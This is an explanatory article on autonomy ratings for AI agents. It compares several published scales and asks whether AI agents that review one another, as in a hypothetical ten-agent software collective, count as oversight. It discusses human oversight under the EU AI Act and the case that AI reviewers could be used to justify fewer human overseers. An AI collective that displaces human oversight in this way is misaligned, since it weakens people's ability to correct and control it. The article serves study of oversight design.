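# Autonomy ratings for groups of AI agents that oversee one another

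## What autonomy ratings measure, and why a self-reviewing collective is hard to place

An autonomy rating measures how far an AI system acts without outside direction, approval or correction. Most of the systems rated are AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending email or changing files. An agent gets a low rating if someone directs each step or approves each action it proposes, and a high rating if it plans and acts for long stretches without anyone stepping in. The rating helps whoever is responsible for the agent decide how much testing and monitoring it needs.

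*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed a five-level scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade 30 prominent agents, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, uses it as the measure of autonomy. Several rival scales are modeled on J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers standard that sorts vehicles into six levels, from no driving automation (0) to full automation (5).

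### Autonomy, capability and agency

Capability is how well an agent performs, and developers usually measure it with benchmark scores. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy does not simply rise with capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended if the task is simple and narrow enough. With the model, tools and environment fixed, the developer can still choose the level of autonomy.

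Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned this into a procedure for use inside ExxonMobil, where they work. They give a system one grade for what it is technically able to do and another for what the company permits it to do. The permission grade cannot exceed the capability grade. Within that limit, the company sets the permitted level by asking how much harm the system could cause, whether anyone could undo its actions, and who would answer for them. When they applied the procedure to one of the company's data engineering agents, the agent scored high on capability, but the company deliberately held it at a lower permitted level. Zheng and colleagues compare this to employment, where a person may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval.

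Not every scale separates the two so clearly. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, distinguishes three kinds of scale, based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent. It places Feng and colleagues' scale in the last group. It places the scale from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) in the first, and describes it as relying on capability benchmarks. That description partly fits, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels describe what a system "can" do. But the same levels also describe how closely someone must watch the system, so "relying on capability benchmarks" seems too strong.

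Agency is harder to define than autonomy because the two groups of researchers use the word differently. Feng and colleagues define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends a good deal on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, working through thousands of sums that nobody looks at. An agent with a web browser and many other tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as the broader concept and autonomy as one of its four dimensions. The other three are efficacy (how much the agent can change its environment), goal complexity and generality.

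In either usage, an autonomy rating does not measure how much damage an agent could do. The unattended calculator, for example, gets a high rating even though it is harmless.

### Two scales in full

Feng and colleagues define levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. Each level includes controls that the agent must offer so that the user can actually fill that role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent must offer |
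|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Does the planning and calls on the agent for particular pieces of work | User-managed planning; invocation or approval before actions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, edits its output freely, can take over at any point | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Supplies expertise, preferences and feedback; can request changes but not take over | Ways to ask for detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
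| 4 | Approver | Clears blockers, provides credentials, signs off consequential actions | Requests for approval; conditions for approval that the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can shut the agent down | An emergency off-switch |

To show that the levels are design choices, the paper describes one agent handling the same request at all five. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. At Level 1, the user does the searching and data analysis, while the agent suggests queries and completes lines of code. At Level 2, the user edits the agent's draft plan, leaves the reading to the agent, and does the analysis. At Level 3, the agent plans and does nearly everything, but stops to ask which literature deserves a closer look. At Level 4, the agent interrupts only for things like a password,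 an access key, or approval of the report's format. At Level 5, the user receives a finished report with code and charts.

They also rated existing products as of June 2025, placing Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the software engineering agent Devin at Level 4. Their Level 5 examples were both research systems: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which attempts scientific research from start to finish.

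The difference between Levels 4 and 5 matters most for what follows. A Level 4 agent that meets a problem it cannot solve goes to its user. A Level 5 agent keeps trying or changes its approach to avoid the problem, and its user can only watch it or switch it off.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy slightly differently, as the capacity to act without external direction or control. In their account, the principal is whoever directs or controls the agent. This is usually a human or a group of humans, but it could be another AI system. Their scale adapts the levels of driving automation to agents in general.

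| Level | Name | What the system does, and what is left to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | No autonomy | Depends wholly on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates |
| A.1 | Restricted | Performs a single automated task; everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight |
| A.2 | Partial | Performs a range of automated tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
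| A.3 | Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently; relies on the principal's input for critical decisions |
| A.4 | High | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances fail, as when the system behaves aberrantly |
| A.5 | Full | Performs all tasks without oversight or control |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard A.5, the top level of their scale, as undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its alignment is robust.

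The two scales number their levels differently. Staufer and colleagues set the minimum autonomy for entry to their index at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, which they equated with Feng and colleagues' Level 2. The scales are more alike at the top, where both distinguish systems that still turn to someone in exceptional cases from systems that never do.

A single product can have more than one autonomy level, even when it involves only one agent and one user. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index operate across a range of levels. In ChatGPT, ordinary chat is at Level 1, while the "deep research" mode ranges from Level 3 to Level 5. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, a person configures the agent at Level 1 or 2, with some AI help, but the finished agent often runs at Levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a change in a database.

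### From approving actions to approving plans

A third scale makes explicit how much a human approves at once, which the other two mostly leave implicit. Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, published it to invite discussion rather than as a finished standard. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) begins at Level 0, where the AI system only informs and humans perform every action. At CSA Level 1, the system can act, but each action waits in a queue until a human approves it. At CSA Level 2, the human approves a plan or a batch of actions, and the system then carries out everything in it.

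Reavis's example for CSA Level 2 is restructuring a body of code. The human approves the plan, and the agent makes the dozens of changes it requires without asking about each one. The human has in a sense authorised every change without looking at any of them, so the number of approvals could be one or dozens, depending on whether one counts the plan or the individual changes.

At CSA Level 3, humans set boundaries and the system decides freely inside them, escalating anything that falls outside. It might approve expenses up to $1,000 and pass larger ones to a person, or change development systems but not live ones. At CSA Level 4, humans watch for anomalies, intervene when something looks wrong and keep a kill switch available, but they approve nothing in advance. CSA Level 5 adds the ability to set goals, and Reavis thinks no enterprise should deploy such a system today.

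All of this assumes that whoever approves, consults or watches is easy to tell apart from the system that acts, which is true when there is one agent and one person.

### Ten agents and one human

In a hypothetical case, ten AI agents maintain a company's software. A planner breaks the work into tasks, six coders write the changes, two reviewers check them, and a release agent puts finished changes into service. Together the agents take 1,000 consequential actions a day, and a different agent in the group approves each one. The reviewers send 80 back for correction, and the release agent passes 5 to a human, who decides them. The same human sets the overall goal and has an off-switch.

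A collective is a group of AI agents that oversee one another, work on a shared task and are rated together as one system. Internal review is the approval, criticism and correction that members give one another, and escalation is passing a decision to a human outside the group. Zheng and colleagues point out that several agents working together can produce behaviour that nobody can attribute to any one component, so they grade the application as a unit. This is a decent reason to give a collective a single rating.

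The example is simplified, but current practice is close to it. InfoQ (2026) reported on a five-month experiment inside OpenAI in which a small team of engineers shipped a test version of a product with about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. OpenAI says its coding agents review their own changes, ask other agents for further reviews, and repeat the cycle until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Humans may review changes but do not have to, and OpenAI has moved almost all of the reviewing to agents.

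The human decides 5 of every 1,000 actions taken by the ten agents. We call this share, 0.5%, the collective's human reach. The human settles the exceptional cases that the release agent sends up, as an approver does at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. This role also fits A.4, where the system handles everything in ordinary circumstances and the principal handles the rest. On Reavis's scale, the closest match is CSA Level 3; Level 2 does not fit because the human does not approve the planner's plans.

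Suppose the company then removes escalation, so the release agent settles the last 5 cases itself. Once the work has begun, the human can still read the reports and use the off-switch, but can do nothing else. This matches the description of Level 5 almost word for word. It also roughly matches A.5. A strict assessor might object that an off-switch is a form of control, but the other descriptions fit worse. The CSA rating also rises by one, to Level 4, but no higher because the human still sets the goal.

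Autonomy scales treat the off-switch differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a four-step scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. Its second-highest step covers a system that acts on its own unless a human steps in to stop it. The collective could sit on that step with or without escalation. Feng and colleagues treat the off-switch as a mark of their highest level, but on the OECD's wording it is enough to keep a system off the highest level.

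Scales even differ on whether handing over to a human raises or lowers a rating. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 scale by Mirsky that also runs from L0 to L5 but counts handing over as an ability. An agent at Mirsky's L2 carries out well-defined sub-tasks alone. To reach L3, it must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and pass control to a human before it gets stuck. *Agents of Chaos* places a set of agents that send email and run commands at L2 because they lack this ability. If the release agent escalates because it can tell which 5 cases are beyond it, escalation counts in its favour on Mirsky's scale but holds its rating down on the others.

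That disagreement is about how to order the levels. The ten agents raise a deeper question about whether review by other agents should count at all. Removing escalation changed how 5 actions a day are handled. The other 995 go through as before, another agent still approves every action, and the reviewers still send back 80 a day. This internal review didn't affect the rating before or after the change. In a third version, the company could drop internal review and keep the 5 escalations. If only the human's role counts, that collective would stay at Level 4, because the human's role would be the same as it was. It would therefore get a lower autonomy rating than the collective in which a second agent approves every action and a human decides none, even though it would take 995 actions a day without any check.

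Changing one word in a level's definition can also move the same ten agents, doing the same work, from near the top of the scale to near the bottom. At CSA Level 1, no action goes ahead without explicit human approval. With "another agent" in place of "human", that definition describes the collective exactly.

A self-reviewing collective is hard to place because the word "outside" in the definition of an autonomy rating can be read in two ways. If the rating is for a single coding agent, the reviewer counts as outside because it is a separate agent that can reject the coding agent's work. Every action is then supervised. If the rating is for the whole collective, the reviewer is part of what is being assessed, so its approval doesn't count as outside approval. Supervision then happens only at the boundary, where humans outside the collective give it goals, receive its results, decide escalated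 cases or shut it down.

Published definitions differ on whether autonomy is measured only relative to humans. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ties autonomy to how far an agent acts without human intervention, and Staufer and colleagues' index likewise uses the word for automation without a human in the loop. But in Feng and colleagues' five-level scale the user may be a human or an AI, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's principal may also be an AI system. The definitions don't divide neatly between two groups of researchers, since Kevin Feng is an author of both the scale and the index.

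The choice also affects measurement. Lassiter and Bent list the human intervention rate, which measures how often a supervisor has to step in with a manual approval, a rollback or some other correction. For the ten agents, the rate per action is 0.5% if only the human counts as a supervisor. If the agents count too, it is 100%, because every action was approved. If only the reviewers' corrections count, and not approvals, it is 8%. All three figures come from the same day's log.

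There are four main ways to rate the collective. One is to count only human oversight, so that the rating depends on what people decide at the collective's boundary and internal review does not affect it. Another is to rate each agent against its own supervisor, human or AI, which produces ten ratings instead of one. A third is to keep a single rating for the collective but count AI review as oversight, so that good enough internal review lowers the rating. The fourth is to replace the single rating with a profile that scores human reach and the quality of internal review separately.

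## The case for counting only human involvement

Of these four approaches, counting only human oversight is closest to the wording of existing law. A philosophical argument for it also treats the collective as a single agent and a reviewer's veto as that agent's self-control.

### Autonomy in European law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses autonomy to determine which systems it covers. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" which infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes those levels as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and the capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial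 intelligence system* (2025) call human involvement and intervention central to the concept. They describe a range from systems in which people perform every task through manual controls to systems that run without any human involvement, which the Commission describes as operating "fully autonomously".

Under this wording, the ten agents are close to the autonomous end of the scale. The reviewers that approve the coders' changes are themselves agents, so 995 of the day's 1,000 actions go ahead without human involvement, no matter how many agents checked them first.

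However, the Act refers to "varying levels" of autonomy without defining a scale. The Commission treats autonomy as a condition that a system either meets or fails, and any reasonable degree of independence is enough. A program that produces a recommendation from inputs someone typed in meets it. The definition therefore supports measuring autonomy relative to humans, but an assessor can't use it to decide whether a collective belongs at Level 4 or Level 5.

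One passage in the guidelines also complicates the human-only reading. The European Commission writes that human involvement can be indirect, through automated controls that let people delegate or supervise a system's operations. A company could argue that its reviewer agents are such controls, because it chose them, wrote their instructions and uses them to enforce its own standards. On that argument, human involvement extends to all 1,000 actions.

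This probably stretches the passage too far. The Commission is explaining which systems are too manual to count as AI, and the controls it describes let humans do the supervising. A dashboard that lets an engineer watch ten agents and halt any of them would fit easily, but a reviewer agent that approves hundreds of changes no human looks at fits only if "delegate" covers handing over the supervision itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

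Other policy definitions of autonomy also refer to humans. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) reviewed how regulators and other industries use the term and settled on "decision autonomy", the ability of an AI system to implement decisions without human oversight. They cite 2005 guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which defines a fully autonomous system as one expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention.

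Cihon and colleagues' own scoring scheme is for systems built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling groups of agents. None of its five attributes includes credit for a group that checks itself. The closest attribute covers how agents interact. A group scores low on it if the developer fixed the sequence of exchanges in advance, and high if the agents can keep exchanging messages without limit. A compulsory review step could lower that score, but only because the developer had fixed the order of events. Agents that arranged their own reviews as they went along could score as more autonomous. Cihon and colleagues list interaction between agents among the things their five attributes leave out, so the lack of credit isn't a considered verdict on internal review.

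### Oversight by natural persons

Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

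Article 14 requires a second check in only one case, and the second checker must also be human. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric features such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. If one agent in a collective proposed matches and another confirmed them, the organisation would still need two people to verify each match before acting on it, however accurate the second agent was.

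That rule is narrow, and Article 14 does not forbid AI review as an extra measure. Providers can build oversight measures into the system itself, and a reviewer agent that flags doubtful changes for an engineer might well be one.

Article 14 also suggests a practical reason to keep internal review out of the rating. It requires oversight to be in proportion to how risky a system is, how autonomous it is and where people use it, so the level of autonomy helps determine how much human oversight a system needs. If AI review lowered the rating, a company could add reviewer agents and use the lower rating to justify fewer human overseers. AI review would then replace human oversight without anyone having decided that it should. Under the human-only approach, a company with good AI reviewers can still cite them as evidence that the risk is low, because Article 14 lists risk separately from autonomy.

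None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them after technical standards and national enforcement bodies fell behind schedule. The high-risk duties, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

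Ten agents maintaining ordinary business software would probably not be high-risk under either annex, so their company may never have to follow Article 14. The article is still evidence of how lawmakers understand oversight.

### A veto as second thoughts

Lawmakers can change a legal definition, but the philosophical argument is meant to hold whatever the law says, because it is based on what kind of thing a collective is.

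Someone who drafts an angry email, reconsiders and deletes it has not been supervised. If the ten agents together form one agent, a reviewer's rejection of a coder's change is similar, because the group corrects itself before acting. The correction then comes from inside the group, and only outside correction lowers an autonomy rating.

The comparison depends on group agents existing. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) argues that they do, because social scientists can't make sense of some organised groups without treating them as agents with goals. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, for example, and some international relations scholars model states as rational players. List adds that if we can't explain how something behaves without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it really has that property, which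 is also why we believe in gravity.

An agent in List's sense represents how things are, has goals or desires about how they should be, and can act on its environment accordingly. It doesn't need to be conscious. Companies and robots can both qualify, and List suggests that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence.

The ten agents plausibly meet all three conditions. Their test results and shared code represent the current state of the software, the human's goal and the planner's task list represent what it should become, and the release agent acts. The frequent disagreements between coders and reviewers don't disqualify the group, because, as List points out, the members of a group agent can be in deep and lasting conflict so long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behaviour.

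List's earlier book with Philip Pettit, *Group Agency* (2011), gives internal correction a larger role. If a group decides every question by majority vote, its answers may contradict one another. For example, three reviewers might have to decide whether to release a software change, with a rule that they release it if and only if it is correct and compatible with older versions.

| | Is it correct? | Is it compatible? | Release it? |
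|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each reviewer's answers are consistent, the majority's answers conflict, because the group has decided that the change meets both conditions and has also decided not to release it. List and Pettit conclude that a group which wants to act as one agent must be able to notice such conflicts and revise its judgements. It might take a provisional vote, compare the result with its earlier decisions, and reopen the matter if they conflict. On this account, checking and correcting its own judgements is part of what makes a group an agent. Internal review would then help to turn the ten agents into one, so it would be hard to describe as supervision from outside.

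Real code review only partly fits List and Pettit's description. A reviewer that rejects a change because it contradicts the planner's design is protecting the collective's consistency, much as they describe, but one that spots a missing bracket is just catching a mistake.

Harry Frankfurt's work on higher-order attitudes, which are attitudes towards one's own desires, makes the comparison with a person more exact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the idea with eating. A dog might eat when it is hungry, but a person can ask why they eat under stress, disapprove of the habit and adopt a policy against it. A coder's proposal is like a desire, and the reviewer's verdict is like the person's attitude towards it. Without reviewers, the collective would be like the dog and act on whatever its members proposed.

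The desires and attitudes Frankfurt describes belong to one mind, whereas the coder and the reviewer are separate programs and may run on models from different companies. The company can also replace the reviewer at short notice, which no employer can do with a person's conscience.

On List's account, a group can still be one agent when its reviewer is separate from the other members, just as a firm can be one agent although its auditors and sales staff are different people. The company's power over the reviewer is more of a problem. If the company uses the reviewer to impose standards that the other nine agents show no sign of pursuing, the reviewer's vetoes look more like supervision by the company than like the group reconsidering its own decisions.

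### How internal review can raise autonomy

Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative from positive freedom. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize negative freedom as freedom from certain external constraints, and positive freedom as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance.

Internal review doesn't change the collective's negative freedom, because the people outside impose the same limits on it with or without reviewers. But the reviewers make the collective more autonomous in the positive sense, because they let it pursue its goal with less human help. They send back 80 changes a day. Without them, a person would have to examine all 1,000 actions to catch the same 80, which would raise human reach from 0.5% to 100%.

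Berlin's own essay presents positive freedom largely as self-mastery, where a person's considered purposes govern what they do, rather than passing impulses. That reading leads to the same conclusion, since a collective that stops its own bad changes has more self-mastery than one that doesn't.

Good internal review does not lower the rating in either sense of freedom, which is a problem for anyone who thinks it should. The driving scale that inspired many agent scales works similarly. At Level 3, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take control. At Level 4, no driver needs to intervene under the specified conditions. Engineers who teach a car to handle its own difficulties are therefore moving it up the scale.

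People who count only human involvement would not usually raise a collective's autonomy rating each time it gained an AI reviewer. Autonomy scales mostly measure autonomy in the negative sense, because they are based on what someone else directs, approves or corrects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that higher levels of autonomy are possible only through less frequent or weaker external direction or oversight. A new reviewer inside the collective does not change how often or how strongly outsiders direct or oversee it. The reviewer may allow the company to withdraw its people, and the rating goes up when the company does so.

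### If the ten agents are only an aggregate

The self-control argument fails if the ten agents do not form a group agent, because there is then no single self in control. List does not count random collections, such as the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, as group agents. He also excludes many cooperating groups, such as workers on strike or villagers who jointly provide a public good, because the agents are still the individuals. Research on multi-agent systems is of limited help in deciding whether the ten agents form a group agent. List notes that computer scientists have typically studied how the members interact and paid less attention to whether the whole becomes an agent.

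His own test, whether we need to ascribe agency to the group to explain what it does, gives some guidance. Suppose one of the six coders breaks down and the planner hands its tasks to another. An observer who knows the collective's goal can predict that the repairs will get done without knowing which coder will do them or how, which supports treating the collective as an agent. Now suppose that ten agents from different suppliers each look after a separate program and review one another's changes on request. As with the villagers, ascribing a goal to the group adds nothing, because each agent's own instructions explain everything it does.

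When each agent is rated separately, a reviewer's veto comes from outside the agent whose work it rejects. If only human control counts, the ratings will generally still be high, because a person decides few or none of each agent's actions. If control by other agents counts too, every agent whose work needs another's approval gets a low rating.

The philosophical argument doesn't establish the human-only view by itself. At most, it shows that a member's veto is not outside control. It gives no reason to ignore a monitoring agent that a different company runs and that can block the collective's releases. Excluding that agent from the rating requires the premise in the legal definitions that control must be human. The best support for this premise is the practical point about Article 14. If people use the rating to decide how much human oversight to provide, oversight by anything else should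 not lower the rating.

An assessor can also rate a group of AI agents as one system without believing that the group is itself an agent, since the AI Act's definition requires only a machine-based system. The reviewers are then components of that system, like the spell-checker in a word processor.

But if the collective's boundary is just wherever someone drew it, the company can redraw it. It could move the two reviewers into a separate product and claim that an outside system now approves every action. A rating that counts only human involvement would not change, because the reviewers are still AI agents. This makes the human-only approach harder to manipulate than any approach whose result depends on which agents count as part of the collective.

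### One grade for careful and careless collectives

Critics can object that this approach ignores how carefully a collective works. The ten agents, after the company has removed escalation, can be compared with a swarm of ten coders whose changes go live as soon as they are written. In both cases a human sets the goal, reads the reports and has an off-switch, and both are at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But the first collective sends back 80 changes a day, while the swarm has nothing to stop comparable faults from reaching customers.

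People who hold the human-only view can accept all of this and reply that autonomy and safety are different quantities. The unattended calculator was highly autonomous but harmless. The company should directly measure how well a collective catches its own mistakes, for instance by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers miss.

Combining human involvement and internal review would also make the rating harder to interpret. If good internal review could bring a collective down to Level 3, a manager who saw "Level 3" would not know whether people were consulting with the agents throughout the work or the agents were just checking one another well. This matters when something goes wrong, because a person is likely to already understand what the agents were doing only if people were involved throughout.

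The reply is a good one if someone measures safety and reports it next to the rating. If the person who approves the deployment sees only the rating, the careful collective and the swarm will look identical to them, and the distinction in principle between autonomy and safety won't help much.

### What follows from a top grade

Anyone who treats a top autonomy grade as a reason not to build or run a system will also find it harder to keep autonomy and safety apart. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, collected statements about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each changes as an agent gains more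 control.

Some benefits grow with autonomy, including how much an agent can do for its user, but so do the risks to privacy, safety and security. Errors can also compound when an agent takes many steps in a row. Mitchell and colleagues found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. Their paper is a reasoned survey of values and doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

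Mitchell and colleagues also cite nuclear false alarms. In one, which they date to 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They present this as a lesson about giving up human control, which seems fair. But people needed other machines to find the error, so the incident also shows the value of having more than one system to compare.

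If risk rises with autonomy, an autonomy rating is some evidence about safety. Autonomy and safety can still be different quantities, provided the claim is that more autonomy means more risk when other things are equal. Two cars travelling at the same speed, for example, can have very different brakes. A top autonomy grade therefore can't show by itself that a particular collective is too dangerous to run, because other things, including internal review, may not be equal.

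Mitchell and colleagues also define their top level differently from the scales that count human approvals. Theirs has five levels:

- the model's output has no effect on what the program does next;
- the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote;
- the model chooses which tools to use and how;
- the model decides which steps to take and when to stop;
- the model writes and runs new code.

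They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and execute code beyond predefined constraints, because such an agent could override human control. A collective that pays refunds using a fixed set of tools and never consults anyone would be at Feng and colleagues' Level 5 but one step below the top of this scale, since its developers still decide which functions exist. The ten software agents are closer to the top because they write and deploy code. Having a person decide 5 cases a day would not change that. It matters more whether the company has set firm limits on what the new code can do and where it can run.

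Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite this paper but are more permissive, since they could accept a fully autonomous system if it were contained, limited and aligned. Their efficacy scale gives some idea of what containment involves. It runs from E.0 to E.5 and combines how much an agent can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. An agent with comprehensive control over a simulation scores E.3, and one with the same control over a physical environment scores E.5. They also define an intermediate category, the mediated environment, in which the agent affects the world only through people who interpret or act on its output.

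The company could run its ten agents without escalation on a copy of its software that it can reset, which would do much to contain them. Live software doesn't fit the three categories as neatly. It isn't a simulation, no person mediates between the release agent and the customers, and the agents touch no physical objects. The company would have to look at what the software controls, which might be the canteen menu or the payroll. The reviewers could help show that the collective reliably does what the company wants, but they wouldn't contain the effects of a bad change they approved.

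List thinks regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or there is an arrangement that transfers liability for what they do, or both. His work supports treating a collective as one agent, but he doesn't think being a single agent is enough to make a collective acceptable, because moral agency requires more than pursuing goals. The ten agents could correct one another's code without being able to judge whether they ought to be doing the work. If they lacked that ability, the company could use them in a high-stakes setting only if it or someone else accepted liability for what they did.

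*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral agency is too onerous because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. If those include internal review, a regulator could consider that review when deciding whether to permit a collective and still give the collective the highest autonomy rating.

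## The case for rating each agent against its own supervisor

A coding agent that cannot release work until another agent approves it has little freedom. The human-only approach still gives it a high rating because the approver is not a person. Some researchers instead treat autonomy as a relation between an agent and its supervisor, which may be another AI system. People already think about employees this way. A clerk whose manager checks every letter has little autonomy, whether the manager answers to a strict board or owns the firm.

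On this view, nobody can say how autonomous the ten agents are without specifying whose supervision they mean. The coders might have little autonomy relative to the planner, while the planner has a great deal relative to the human.

### AI systems as users and principals

Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request for its services. They note that in systems with several agents, the user is commonly another agent. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot requests help from a specialist medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent replies with questions, it does not become the chatbot's user, because it did not start the exchange.

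The levels describe the role of an agent's user, and that user can be another agent, so a rating can leave humans out. Suppose the medical agent does most of the work but consults the chatbot about the patient's age and which symptoms matter most. That fits Level 3, where the user is a consultant, even if the patient never learns that the medical agent exists.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are less consistent. Their definition of autonomy allows for an AI principal, but when they discuss governance, they describe autonomy as the degree to which a system can operate independently of humans. The two descriptions lead to the same rating for an agent that a person directs but different ratings for a coder that a planner directs, so their paper can support either approach.

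Feng and colleagues' levels allow an agent's user to be another AI, but some later frameworks that borrow the levels leave this out. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* applies them to an agent's relation with its human user. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which is about designing agents for regulated settings, presents them as ways to divide control, review and responsibility between the human and the agent. Rating only the relation with the human is enough when one agent works for one person, but it gives no level for the relation between a planner agent and its coding agents.

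In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a framework in which either side of a delegation can be a human or an AI. Autonomy is one of the terms of the delegation, like how closely the delegator monitors the work. A delegator might assign a narrow task with a strict specification, or let the other side break up the objective and choose its own sub-goals. The delegator can also change those terms as its trust in the other side changes. The same agent could therefore have a lot of autonomy in a job for one delegator and very little in a job for another.

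### A graph of who supervises whom

A developer can draw these relations as a graph, with a node for each human or agent and an arrow from each user to every agent it makes requests of. Each arrow is labeled with the agent's autonomy level when it works for that user.

In the example of the ten software agents, suppose the human gives the goal to the planner and separately asks the release agent to put finished changes into service. The planner assigns all the coding and reviewing.

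| Arrow | What the user does after making the request | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Human to planner | Reads reports | 5 |
| Human to release agent | Decides the 5 cases a day that it escalates | 4 |
| Planner to each of the 6 coders | Answers questions about the design and asks for changes | 3 |
| Planner to each of the 2 reviewers | Receives their verdicts | 5 |

There are ten arrows and so ten ratings. A human-only assessor would look at the first two rows and ignore the rest.

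The graph shows the developer where each agent goes for help when it is stuck. A coder that finds its task ambiguous asks the planner, but the planner asks nobody. If the planner has misunderstood the human's goal, the coders' questions won't expose the mistake, because the planner will answer them in line with its misunderstanding.

The number of arrows leaving an agent also shows how much supervising it has to do. Managers can effectively oversee only a limited number of workers, known as their span of control, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI supervisors to have limits too. The planner already answers questions from six coders. If the developer moved the coders down to Level 2, the planner would have to work alongside all six and be ready to take over from any of them.

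The levels can also guide testing. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers focus on long-term planning in agents at Levels 4 and 5. For agents at Levels 2 and 3, they suggest focusing on the parts that decide when and how to ask the user for feedback. For the ten agents, this means checking whether the planner's plans remain sound over weeks of work and whether the coders ask questions when they should.

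Some designers already set levels agent by agent. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a system for running mines in which each agent can have one of three settings. The agent can suggest an action and leave the decision to a human dispatcher, act once it has explicit approval, or take reversible actions by itself if people have authorised them in advance. The settings can also differ by type of situation, so one agent may need approval for some decisions and not for others. A full graph would then need several levels on the same arrow.

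### Autonomy certificates

If agents from different developers are to work together, each developer needs to know how the others' agents behave. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue each agent an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.

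To get a certificate, the developer would give the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a revised case. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's specifications or environment, such as by adding a tool that can alter a database.

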